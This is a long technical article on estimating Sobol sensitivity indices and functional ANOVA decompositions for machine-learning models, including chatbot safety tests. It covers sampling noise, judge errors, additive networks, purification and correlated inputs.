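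Another technique, Latin hypercube sampling, divides the range of each input into N equal slices and takes one point from each. According to Zhang and Chen, it lowers the variance of pick-freeze estimates, but nobody has proved that the error shrinks at a faster rate. Puy and colleagues cite evidence that plain random sampling can do better when interactions among many inputs are important. Neither technique reduces the randomness in a chatbot's answers, which is often the larger problem. When failures are rare, importance sampling, which oversamples risky prompts and reweights the results, may help more.

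A tester can calculate a confidence interval without any new queries by bootstrapping. The tester draws N rows at random from the original N, with repeats allowed, recalculates the indices, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results for each index form its interval. Each draw must take row j from A, B and every hybrid together, because the formulas compare those rows. As an alternative for large N, *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* (2013) derives the joint distribution of the estimates and uses it to test whether an index is zero and whether one index exceeds another.

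The scope of a confidence interval depends on what the tester resampled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise in a model's repeated answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. If all 12,000 prompts are built from the same fifty harmful requests, an interval from a bootstrap over rows applies only to those fifty. To generalise to other requests, the tester has to resample the requests too. No bootstrap can reveal a bias present in every row.

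### Using old data or a cheap substitute

Given-data methods estimate first-order indices from any collection of inputs and outputs, such as the logs of earlier tests, so they can be used when the tester can't choose the queries or has none left. The analyst sorts the data into bins by the value of one feature and calculates the variance of the scores within each bin. Dividing the average of these variances by the total variance gives the fraction of the variance that the feature leaves unexplained. Repeating this for every feature needs no further queries, whereas pick-freeze needs more queries as the number of features grows.

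In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. They found that the usual bins, which hold equal numbers of points, can bias the results substantially even in large samples. A prompt factor with a few distinct values avoids this problem, because each value can have its own bin. Total indices need far more data, so Portone and colleagues consider only first-order indices. In one example with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, noise in the many tiny indices pushed their sum far above 1, the theoretical maximum.

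The shortcut of averaging the scores for each value of a factor and taking the variance of those averages is biased upward. Zhang and Chen give the bias as the unexplained variance divided by the number of responses per value. If a log contains 100 system prompts with ten responses each, and the system prompt has no effect, the shortcut would still attribute about 10% of the variance to it. Logs of real use have a further problem, because their features are usually correlated.

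The other way to save queries is to fit a surrogate (also called an emulator or metamodel), a statistical model that approximates the original and takes almost no compute to run. The tester queries the real model a limited number of times, fits the surrogate to the outputs and calculates the indices from the surrogate. In Francom and Nachtsheim's ten-input engineering example, a surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs gave about the same first-order and total indices as two million runs of the model itself. Pick-freeze estimates from nearly 1,000 runs were fairly uncertain. The surrogate remained the most accurate option until tens of thousands of runs were available. However, the model in this example was a physical formula with numerical inputs, and a chatbot's response to a change of wording may be much less regular.

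Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, splits the error of a surrogate-based first-order index into two parts. One comes from averaging over a finite number of points. The other comes from the difference between the surrogate and the real model, and it remains no matter how many times the analyst runs the surrogate.

Some surrogates provide a range of plausible fits. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes calculating the indices for each fit, which shows how uncertain they are. But these fits cannot reflect input combinations missing from the data. If child patients and unfamiliar units each occur in 1% of requests, their interaction accounts for 16% of the variance, yet a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no request with both. A surrogate fitted to that sample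 would have to extrapolate the risk for the combination, so the tester should deliberately add such requests and check the surrogate's predictions on fresh queries. For on-off features, another option is sparse Fourier search, which looks directly for the few large interactions.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

Pick-freeze was designed for simulations that always return the same output for the same input, but chatbots normally choose each word partly at random. If the medication assistant has an 80% risk of recommending an unsafe dose, a tester who asks once can't observe that risk directly, only whether the dose was safe (scored 0) or unsafe (scored 1).

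When each feature is present half the time, 26% of all answers are unsafe, so the variance of the single scores is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The variance of the four risks is 0.0986. The remaining 0.0938, or 49% of the variance, is sampling noise, which is p(1 − p) for a request with risk p, averaged over the four kinds of request.

We can add a third feature that has no effect on the assistant, such as the ward number. Rows A_j and C(ward)_j describe the same patient and the same units, so both have the same risk p. But the tester gets a new answer for each row, and the two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the average squared difference is therefore 0.0938 instead of zero. Jansen's formula divides this by 0.1924, which gives the ward number a total index of about 0.49. In effect, the formula measures the total index of the feature and the randomness combined.

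The first-order formula instead subtracts half the average squared difference between B_j and C(i)_j from the total variance, then divides by V. The answers for those rows are also independent, so both quantities contain the noise, and it cancels in the subtraction. The numerator is therefore correct on average, but the denominator is still too large, so the first-order indices come out at roughly half their true values.

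| | Exact risks | One answer per row | Ten answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child patient, first-order | 37% | 19% | 33% |
| Units, first-order | 41% | 21% | 37% |
| Ward number, first-order | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Child patient, total | 59% | 79% | 63% |
| Units, total | 63% | 81% | 67% |
| Ward number, total | 0% | 49% | 9% |

With one answer per row, the gap between the total and first-order indices for the units grows from 23 to 60 percentage points. An analyst who took such gaps as evidence of interactions would wrongly conclude that the assistant fails mainly because of complicated combinations of inputs. Adding more rows would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

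The amount of noise varies with the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounted for 11% of the variation in the originality of language models' ideas and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% and 4%, respectively. According to the paper, ignoring sampling noise can inflate the apparent effect of prompts.

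### Removing the noise

The most direct remedy is to ask several times and average. With m answers per row, the noise falls to 0.0938 ÷ m, so ten answers leave the ward number with a total index of 9% and a hundred leave it with 1%. Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off*, give the corresponding formula for first-order indices. For a fixed m, the estimate settles at the true index multiplied by

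1 − noise ÷ (noise + m × variance of the true rates)

For the assistant, this factor is 0.51 with one answer and 0.91 with ten. But collecting ten answers per row increases the number of queries from 12,000 to 120,000. If the budget is fixed, more repetitions mean fewer rows, so the tester explores less of the input space.

It is often cheaper to measure the noise and subtract it. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, add a dummy input that the model never sees. In a chatbot test, this simply means sending every prompt in A a second time, which raises the cost from N(d + 2) to N(d + 3), or from 12,000 to 13,000 queries. The total index of the dummy, T₀, is the share of variance due to noise. The corrected indices are

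first-order: S ÷ (1 − T₀)

total: (T − T₀) ÷ (1 − T₀)

For the units, these formulas turn 21% and 81% back into 41% and 63%. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko assume that the noise does not depend on the inputs, which is false for yes-or-no scores. Here the noise is 0.02 for an adult with familiar units and 0.16 for a child with unfamiliar ones. The formulas still hold because the average of the answers to any prompt is its true risk.

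The correction removes the bias but increases the random error, as Kotlyarov and Prikhodko found on two textbook functions. With one answer per row and N = 1,000, the corrected total index of the ward number would average zero with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The tester could not tell a feature with a total index of 5% from one with no influence. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 48,000 rows, or more than 600,000 queries with ten factors.

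If the assistant must answer with one of a few fixed options and the interface returns the probability of each, a single query gives the exact risk, without sampling noise. This rarely works for harmful compliance, which depends on a long free response. Some interfaces return the probability that the response begins with a refusal, but that is a different safety score, since a model can start by refusing and then comply.

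Wang points out that lowering the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, changes the average score as well as the noise. If setting it to zero made the medication assistant always produce its more likely outcome, the assistant would fail every time for a child with unfamiliar units and never otherwise. Each main effect and the interaction would then account for a third of the variance, so the indices would describe a different assistant from the one in use.

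Fixing the random seed, so that every query uses the same sequence of random numbers, preserves the average. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) describes this as a standard trick for simulations. It is less dependable for chatbots, because a harmless change to the prompt can shift the word probabilities and produce a different response.

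### Errors by the judge

Most large tests use another language model to decide whether each response is harmful. The judge's sensitivity is the proportion of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of harmless ones it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate of harm and the rate the judge reports:

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

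If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every prompt, its errors only rescale and shift the rates. Rescaling multiplies every variance by the same factor, so Sobol indices calculated from the rates do not change. The errors still add noise to single answers. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, noise in the medication example rises from 49% to 70% of the variance.

Errors that depend on the prompt are worse, because they produce apparent effects that the model doesn't have. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the responses could raise a safety judge's rate of missed harm by as much as 0.24. Suppose a chatbot complies with half of all harmful requests whether or not the prompt asks for a story, and the judge misses 5% of the harmful responses in plain prose and 29% of those in story form. The reported compliance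 rates would be 47.5% for plain prose and 35.5% for stories. The story factor would account for all the variance between prompts, although it has no effect on how often the chatbot complies.

Such errors also distort comparisons between attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the judges' reliability varied with the attack, the model under test and the topic. Some of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that tries many versions of a prompt until one works, came from harmless responses that the judge labelled harmful. An index for "type of attack" would include this error.

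Asking the chatbot or the judge again does not help, because the same kind of mistake recurs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a set of human-labelled responses, then solves the formula above for the true rate. Applying one pair of estimates to every prompt corrects the overall rate but leaves the indices unchanged, because it rescales every prompt's rate by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount. To correct the indices, the tester needs separate estimates for each value of any factor that might affect the judge.

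With ten factors of four values each, 400 labelled responses would give about 100 per value, because every response counts towards all ten factors. If only a tenth of the responses are harmful, the judge's sensitivity for each value is estimated from about ten responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can be unstable when the labelled set is small. The tester may do better to label extra responses for the one or two factors most likely to mislead the judge, such as style and language.

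## Does the network have to learn orthogonal components?

A network does not have to learn orthogonal components for functional ANOVA to work. An analyst computes the components from averages of the trained model's outputs, so it does not matter how the model produces those outputs. Some networks are themselves sums of separate functions, one for each feature or pair of features, but those functions need not be the functional ANOVA components. Interpretability researchers also speak of orthogonal directions, but they mean vectors of activations, and the angle between two such vectors does not affect whether the functional ANOVA components are orthogonal.

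### Every network has a decomposition

The earlier proof of orthogonality assumed independent inputs and a score with finite variance. Under those conditions the decomposition is explicit and unique for any model, as Ferrere and colleagues note, including an untrained network with random weights or a lookup table. A score between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harmful compliance, always has finite variance, but a log-probability may not, because it is minus infinity when the model gives an answer zero probability.

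The components depend only on the model's outputs and the input distribution. If a company replaces its chatbot with a smaller network that gives exactly the same answers, every component and Sobol index stays the same, even though the internals differ. A large interaction between fictional framing and a rare language therefore does not show that any part of the network detects the combination.

Training does affect whether the decomposition is useful. With ten independent on-off features, each present half the time, a network could refuse whenever an odd number of them is present. Its components would be orthogonal, but the ten-way interaction would account for all the variance, and every other index would be zero. In real functions, individual inputs and interactions among a few of them usually account for most of the variance. In *Neural-ANOVA*, Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024) decomposed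 networks they had trained on several engineering problems, including a simulated piston with seven inputs. For the piston, with the output scaled to run from 0 to 1, the main effects alone left a typical error of 0.039. Adding interactions between pairs of inputs reduced it to 0.016, adding those among three inputs reduced it to 0.003, and adding those among four reduced it to 0.0003.

### One function, several readings

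A neural additive model consists of a small network for each feature, and its prediction is the sum of their outputs. Anyone can plot a feature's contribution as a curve and read it, which appeals to lenders and hospitals that have to justify decisions. Some versions add a small network for each pair of features. Readers then treat the model's terms as its main effects and interactions without computing a decomposition, but those terms are not unique.

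Let A and B be on-off features again, and take an assistant that fails only when both are present, so that its score is AB. The following identity holds for every value of A and B:

AB = 1/4 + (A − 1/2)/2 + (B − 1/2)/2 + (A − 1/2)(B − 1/2)

An additive network could learn the left side, where AB is the only term, or the right side, which has a constant, two main effects and a smaller pair term. The two versions make identical predictions, so they have the same training error and no amount of data can favour one over the other. But a reader would conclude from the first that the failures are all interaction, and from the second that the main effects account for two thirds of the variance when each feature is present half the time.

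Even the direction of an effect can be ambiguous. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give an example that they take from earlier work:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

On the left, the term for x₁ alone rises as x₁ increases, and on the right it falls. If x₁ were an applicant's age in a lending model, one auditor could read the left-hand term and report that the model favours older applicants, while another could read the right-hand term and report that it penalises them.

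For additive networks, orthogonality is useful as a rule for choosing among equivalent versions. If A and B are independent and each is present half the time, only the right side of the AB identity has orthogonal components. A developer can apply the rule after training or build it into the network.

### Purifying a trained model

Lengerich and colleagues apply the rule after training, by the row-and-column procedure mentioned earlier, which they call purification. It starts with the interactions of the highest order and works down. For the AB assistant, it takes three steps:

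1. Average the pair table over B for each value of A. Subtract these averages from the table and add them to A's term.
2. Average the new table over A for each value of B. Subtract these averages and add them to B's term.
3. Subtract the average of each single-feature term from that term and add it to the constant.

| | Pair term at (A, B) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | A's term at 0 and 1 | B's term at 0 and 1 | Constant |
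|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0, 0, −1/2, +1/2 | 0, +1/2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | +1/4, −1/4, −1/4, +1/4 | 0, +1/2 | −1/4, +1/4 | 0 |
| After step 3 | +1/4, −1/4, −1/4, +1/4 | −1/4, +1/4 | −1/4, +1/4 | 1/4 |

The last row is the right side of the identity. Each step moves an amount from one term to another, so the predictions never change.

Like any functional ANOVA, the purified version is unique only for a given input distribution. When the features are correlated, correcting the columns can undo some of the correction to the rows, so the procedure has to repeat. Lengerich and colleagues proved that the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. In their simulations, nearly all the change happened in the first pass.

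They then tried purification on models of real data, including one that imitated COMPAS, a commercial tool whose predictions of reoffending guide bail decisions in the United States. Before purification, many main effects in one type of tree model had the opposite sign to those in other additive models. Purifying a version with pair terms brought its main effects much closer to the others, although their strength still depended on the distribution used for the averages. An auditor who read the unpurified terms could have been wrong about whether the model put a group at an advantage or a disadvantage.

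In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude made property look most expensive in the Pacific Ocean. This was a side effect of high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared after purification. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age but clearly changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions. These changes occurred even though the training method fits main effects first to keep them out of the interactions.

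Purification can also change the conclusions of research on learning methods. An earlier study tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can detect interactions between genetic variants, and its results looked discouraging. The study simulated data from five formulas, with names such as "interaction only" and "synergistic". Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas and found that four of them contained interactions of equal strength, but that the main effects were three times as strong in the "synergistic" formula as in the "interaction only" one. They interpret this to mean that random forests do find interactions, but more readily between variables with strong main effects.

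The exact algorithm works only on a model made of tables, such as a set of decision trees. To use it on a neural network, an analyst would have to approximate the network with such a model and purify the approximation instead.

### Building the rule into the network

Park and colleagues made the rule part of the network's design. Their building block for a single feature is a smooth step, with one height on the left and another on the right:

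φ(x) = 1 − s(x) + c·s(x), with c = −(1 − η)/η

Here s is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, and η is its average over the feature's distribution. Training adjusts the step's position and steepness, but the formula for c always makes the block average to zero. If the step is sharp and half the cases lie on each side, the block's height is +1 on the left and −1 on the right. If only a tenth of the cases lie on the right, the heights are +1 and −9. The block for a pair of features is the product of two single-feature blocks, so it averages to zero over either feature, just as (A − 1/2)(B − 1/2) does. The network therefore satisfies the rule throughout training, and ordinary training methods work on it.

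To test stability, Park and colleagues fitted each type of model to ten random samples from each of nine datasets. They measured what share of a component's average squared size came from disagreement among the ten fits. For house prices with pair terms, disagreement accounted for 3.5% in their design and 7.1% and 7.5% in two existing additive networks. Across the nine datasets, with and without pair terms, their design was the most stable in 17 of 18 comparisons.

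They also generated artificial data with known components and ranked the components of each fitted model by size. They scored each ranking by the chance that a real component ranks above a spurious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their design scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on three problems. The neural additive model with pair terms scored between 0.31 and 0.38, worse than guessing. Someone who took that model's largest terms to be the main causes would mostly have picked terms that had no part in generating the data.

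The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. Among ten models on the nine real datasets, the version with pair terms tied with XGBoost, a widely used tree method, for the best average rank and beat an ordinary deep network. XGBoost was clearly better on house prices, with a typical error of 0.452 against 0.512.

Training can find different functions, even though each function has a unique decomposition. Park and colleagues trained a model to predict the gender label of photographs from attributes such as "no beard" and "wearing lipstick". Without further constraints, the curves for these attributes could run opposite to common sense. Forcing the curves to run in the expected direction gave similar accuracy. The two models are different functions, so purification could not turn one into the other. Such attributes tend to occur together, so a model can probably give one of them a wrong effect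 and compensate with the others.

The number of terms is another limit. Park and colleagues' largest dataset had 699 features, which form 243,951 pairs, so they used a separate method to select pairs before training. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead search for the components during training, which makes higher-order interactions computationally feasible.

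Neural-ANOVA avoids the additive form. If a function G has the derivative f, then the average of f between 0 and 1 is G(1) − G(0). Limmer and colleagues train a network G so that its mixed derivative, taken once with respect to each input, matches the data. They can calculate every average in the decomposition by evaluating G or its derivatives at the ends of the input ranges, without random sampling. On a standard test function with three inputs, they estimated that two main effects account for 30.5% and 43.9% of the variance and an interaction for 25.6%. The true values are 31.4%, 44.2% and 24.4%.

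Learning orthogonal components slows training and sometimes worsens the fit. On the piston problem, training took about 14 minutes instead of two. On concrete-strength data with eight inputs and 1,030 samples, the typical error was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for an ordinary network. Limmer and colleagues found the calculations satisfactory for up to about ten inputs, which is enough for a designed set of prompt factors but not for treating each word of a prompt as an input.

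### The asthma term

Readable components can reveal unexpected effects that a model has learned. In *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on medical records to predict deaths from pneumonia. Lengerich and colleagues recount that having asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Taken as medical advice, this is dangerous, because asthma makes a lung infection more serious. But the pattern could be real in the records, because hospitals may treat asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively, so that fewer of them die. A hospital that then used the predictions to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that had kept these patients alive. Testing the model's accuracy on more records would not expose the problem, since those records contain the same pattern. A doctor who sees the asthma term can object to it, and a developer can correct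 that term without changing the rest of the model.

A tester who can only query a model could make the same discovery by switching asthma on and off across many patient records and averaging the difference in predicted risk, which gives the main effect with its sign. The Sobol index would help much less. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, asthma lowers the predicted risk by 5 percentage points, and predicted risks have a standard deviation of 15 points. Asthma's first-order index would then be 1%, and an analyst who screened features by their indices would discard it.

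The sign of the term is also meaningful only once the components are unique. If the model contained a pair term for asthma and age, that term could include part of asthma's effect, and the effect shown by the curve for asthma alone could be positive or negative. The developer should purify the model before anyone interprets the curve.

### Fitting an additive copy

Most deployed models are not additive, and replacing them may not be an option. An analyst can instead fit an additive surrogate to the model's outputs and interpret that. This is difficult because there are many possible terms. For example, fifty features form 19,600 groups of three.

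*Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the black-box model to rule out interactions before fitting anything. It measures how much the effect of changing a feature varies with the other features. For the medication assistant, switching to unfamiliar units raises the risk by 10 percentage points for an adult and by 70 for a child, so the units must interact with at least one other feature. If the increase were the same for every patient, the units could not interact with anything, and the analyst could drop every group of features that contains them. The same test applies to pairs. The method considers a group of three only if all three of its pairs have passed, which keeps the number of candidates small.

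On ten artificial problems, Choi and colleagues scored how well each method ranked real pairs above spurious ones. Meta-ANOVA, which doesn't use the model's internals, averaged 0.92. Two methods that use a neural network's weights did only slightly better on average, scoring 0.95 and 0.96. The gap was larger on two of the ten problems, where Meta-ANOVA scored about 0.75 and the methods with access to the weights scored between 0.88 and 0.97.

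They then compared additive copies with the original models on real data:

| Dataset | Measure | Original | Additive copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Age of abalone | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.432 | 0.427 |
| German credit | Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.778 |
| Online news | Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.720 |
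| Printed letters | Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.996 | 0.994 |

These figures measure how well each model predicts the true outcomes, but an auditor needs to know how often the copy agrees with the original. Two credit models that are each right about 90% of applicants could disagree about 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. The auditor should therefore compare the two models case by case and focus on the cases where they differ. The copies are also harder to read than a model that only adds up single-feature effects, because all but the one for German credit allowed interactions of up to four features.

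*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fits a simpler surrogate to the network's outputs. It divides each feature's range into a few bins, fits a table for each feature and each pair of features, and then centres the tables so that every row and column sums to zero. In most of the paper's tests on tabular data, this identified the network's strongest interactions more accurately than five methods based on Shapley values. These tests used the network's own functional ANOVA interactions as the target, which suits ORACLE because it estimates those interactions. On a measure designed around interventions, the Shapley methods were sometimes as good or slightly better.

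Their experiments on aircraft noise data with five inputs suggest that the fitting step may be unnecessary in small problems. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the interactions, the full method scored 0.91, while averaging the network's outputs for each pair of features, without fitting a joint surrogate, scored 0.99. Scores fell from 0.98 with five bins per feature to 0.85 with nine, because finer grids left too few cases in each cell.

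Kim and colleagues also tried the method on the internal numerical features that networks compute from images and text, where it was less competitive. These features are entangled and rarely have a meaning a person could name. For a language model, such a surrogate is better suited to factors a tester designed, such as the topic or the wording of a system prompt.

### Directions inside a network

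Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs, whereas two directions inside a network are orthogonal if they are at right angles. For example, a network with two internal units can compute A + 2B in more than one way. It could store A in the first unit and B in the second, then add the first to twice the second. The directions for A and B are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Or it could store A + B in the first unit and B in the second, then add the two. The directions are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same functional ANOVA components, which are orthogonal whenever A and B are independent.

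Inputs represented along perpendicular directions can still interact. If the first network subtracted 1 from the sum of its two units and replaced any negative result with zero, it would compute AB. So if a safety researcher finds that a model represents "fiction" and "weapons" along perpendicular directions, they cannot conclude that the two affect refusals separately.

Sobol-style indices can still be useful inside a network if the analyst treats its parts as the inputs. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) does this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which gathers information from earlier words, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Each block adds a vector to a running total that later layers read. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 24 blocks across its 12 layers.

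Guo and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts that each ask for a fact, and scored the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. For each block, they replaced its vector at the final position with the one it had produced for a similar prompt, then ran the rest of the network as usual. The swap index is the average squared change in the score divided by twice the score's variance, which has the same form as Jansen's formula for a total index. They calculated a second index the same way, but replaced the vector with zeros.

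The swap index ranked the first layer's MLP block 1st of the 24. Three standard measures of importance ranked it 9th, 11th and 13th. One deletes the block's output, another measures how far the output directly favours the correct answer, and the third estimates the block's effect from gradients. In a prompt about the owner of Yahoo! Tech, replacing the block's vector with the one from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from 1st place to 95th. Over all the prompts, the swap index for this block was 2.3 times the deletion index, so swapping in the wrong content did more damage than deleting the block's output.

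Further swaps showed that the block mainly carries information about which relation the prompt asks for, such as citizenship or profession. Its swap index was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation, 0.172 when they had the same subject, and 0.081 when they asked about the same relation. An attention block in a late layer showed the reverse pattern, so it mainly carries information about the subject. Guo and colleagues also held the late layers at their original outputs during a swap in the first layer, which undid 82% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore passes through the late layers rather than directly to the output.

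These are experiments on the network itself, so they support causal claims that a decomposition of inputs and outputs cannot. But the indices are not shares of variance, because true Sobol indices require inputs that vary independently. Here, all 24 blocks respond to the same prompt, and early blocks influence later ones. Guo and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error, but choosing more similar prompts does not reduce the part that comes from this dependence. For some blocks the index exceeded 1, which is impossible for a true Sobol index, and they did not interpret those blocks.

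A block's role also changed with the task. When the task was to identify which of two people a sentence referred to, deleting the first MLP block did more damage than swapping its content. In a second, larger model, the most important block for recalling facts was instead the first layer's attention block. The finding that the first MLP block carries the relation was therefore shown for one model, one task and one position in the prompt.

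The index also does not show how a block does its calculation. A swap replaces the whole vector, so the result would be the same whether the block stored relations and subjects along perpendicular or overlapping directions. To find the directions, a researcher would have to alter the vector along one direction at a time.

These experiments require access to the network's activations, so a developer could run them but a customer of a commercial chatbot could not. All three tasks that Guo and colleagues tested have single-token answers (a token is a word or part of one), while a refusal or a harmful answer runs to many words. They describe how to extend the score to longer answers by summing over the tokens, but only in theory.

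## What happens when the input features are correlated?

If the inputs are correlated, the components of functional ANOVA are no longer orthogonal, and their variances no longer add up to the variance of the output. For example, suppose f = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and have correlation ρ. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives exact formulas for weighted sums of normally distributed inputs. In this example, each input has a first-order index of (1 + ρ)/2 and a total index of (1 − ρ)/2.

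| | ρ = −0.8 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each input | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total index of each input | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the first-order indices | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 minus that sum | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the first-order indices add up to 1.8 and exceed the total indices, which cannot happen with independent inputs. An analyst would normally report the last row as the interaction's share of the variance, but a share cannot be −80%. A correlation of −0.8 is more misleading, because the figures look normal and suggest that an interaction accounts for 80% of the variance, even though the function has no interaction.

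Each index can still be interpreted on its own. Learning X₁ reduces the variance by 90% because X₁ also reveals most of X₂. Once X₂ is known, only 10% of the variance remains for X₁ to explain. The two figures overlap, so they can't be parts of one total. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) points out that the first-order index still identifies the input that would reduce the variance most if fixed. But fixing an input also shifts the distribution of every input correlated with it.

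An input that the model never uses can have a large first-order index. If f = X₁ and the correlation is again 0.8, X₂ has a first-order index of 0.64 and a total index of 0. The total index is the safer guide here, but an analyst can't always drop several inputs together just because each has a total index of zero. If X₁ and X₂ were exact copies of each other, both would have a total index of zero in the sum X₁ + X₂, and dropping both would remove all information about the output.

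Correlation also makes pick-freeze estimates wrong, because each hybrid row combines a value from one row with the remaining values of an unrelated row, which destroys the correlation. For the sum with ρ = 0.8, Jansen's formulas would give a first-order index of 0.72 and a total index of 0.28, while the correct values are 0.9 and 0.1. To get these, the tester has to draw the swapped features from their conditional distribution given the unchanged features, which is often unknown. Given-data methods avoid the problem for first-order indices because they only sort existing data by the value of one feature.

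### Filling in the other features

Fumagalli and colleagues compare three ways of filling in the other features: baseline, marginal and conditional averaging. These can give very different answers for the medication assistant. Suppose 40% of requests concern children and use unfamiliar units, 40% concern adults and use familiar units, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Half of the requests still concern children and half still use unfamiliar units, but the two features now have a correlation of 0.6.

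| Method | Patients assumed | Added risk from unfamiliar units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: adult | All adults | 10 points |
| Baseline: child | All children | 70 points |
| Marginal | Half children, whatever the units | 40 points |
| Conditional | 80% children with unfamiliar units, 20% with familiar | 63 points |

All four figures correctly describe the same assistant. The baseline method requires the least computation because it needs no averaging, but its result depends on the reference case the analyst chooses. This choice doesn't change the size of an effect in a plain weighted sum, but it does when features interact.

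Marginal averaging ignores the correlation, so it queries the model on combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur. A lender's model might have to score a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. No training data constrained the model's output for such a person, so the average would include a value that could be almost anything. This objection is weaker for a chatbot, since a user can type any combination of topic and language, but masking out words can still produce text that users would rarely or never type.

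Conditional averaging keeps to realistic inputs, but it attributes to each feature the effects of features correlated with it. The 63 points in the table, for example, include much of the risk of treating children. Conditional averaging can also produce interaction terms for a model that has no interactions. For X₁ + X₂ with a correlation of 0.8, the formulas given by Fumagalli and colleagues produce main effects of 1.8X₁ and 1.8X₂, and an interaction term of −0.8X₁ − 0.8X₂ that cancels the excess.

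Marginal averaging is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know how the model responds to a feature, provided the unusual feature combinations are possible, while conditional averaging is better for comparing risk across the requests the model actually receives.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

A weaker form of orthogonality can separate main effects from interactions. According to Ferrere and colleagues, the principle appeared in Charles Stone's work in 1994, and Jianhua Huang stated it explicitly in 1998. In 2007 Giles Hooker recast it as an optimisation problem and called the result the generalized functional ANOVA. The components must add up to f, and each must be orthogonal to every function of any smaller group of its own features. An interaction between A and B must therefore be orthogonal to any function of A alone or B alone, but the main effects of A and B need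 not be orthogonal to each other.

For two on-off features, the interaction has a simple form, which follows from the formula that Ferrere and colleagues derived for categorical inputs. Give the four combinations the signs +, −, −, + and divide each sign by the combination's frequency. When we then average over the requests, the frequencies cancel, and so do the signs along every row and column. For the correlated medication assistant, this gives the following components around a mean of 0.35:

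| Request | Frequency | f_A | f_B | f_AB | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, familiar units | 40% | −0.19 | −0.20 | +0.06 | 0.02 |
| Child, familiar units | 10% | +0.19 | −0.20 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| Adult, unfamiliar units | 10% | −0.19 | +0.20 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Child, unfamiliar units | 40% | +0.19 | +0.20 | +0.06 | 0.80 |

In this symmetrical case, the main effects are the same as when the features were independent, but the interaction is larger for rare combinations and smaller for common ones.

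Some of the variance still doesn't belong to any single component. The child patient accounts for 27% of it, the units for 29% and the interaction for 11%. The remaining third comes from the covariance between the two main effects, which exists because the two risks tend to occur together. An analyst could count this covariance as a separate item, or give each component a share according to its covariance with the whole output.

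Such shares add up to 1, but Iooss and Prieur warn that indices built on this decomposition can be negative. For example, if f = X₁ − 0.5X₂ and the correlation is 0.8, the shares are 133% for X₁ and −33% for X₂. The share for X₂ is negative because the X₂ term cancels some of the variation that X₁ produces, so the output would vary more without it. But this means the shares can't be read as parts of a whole. Iooss and Prieur prefer Shapley effects, which are never negative and always add up to 1.

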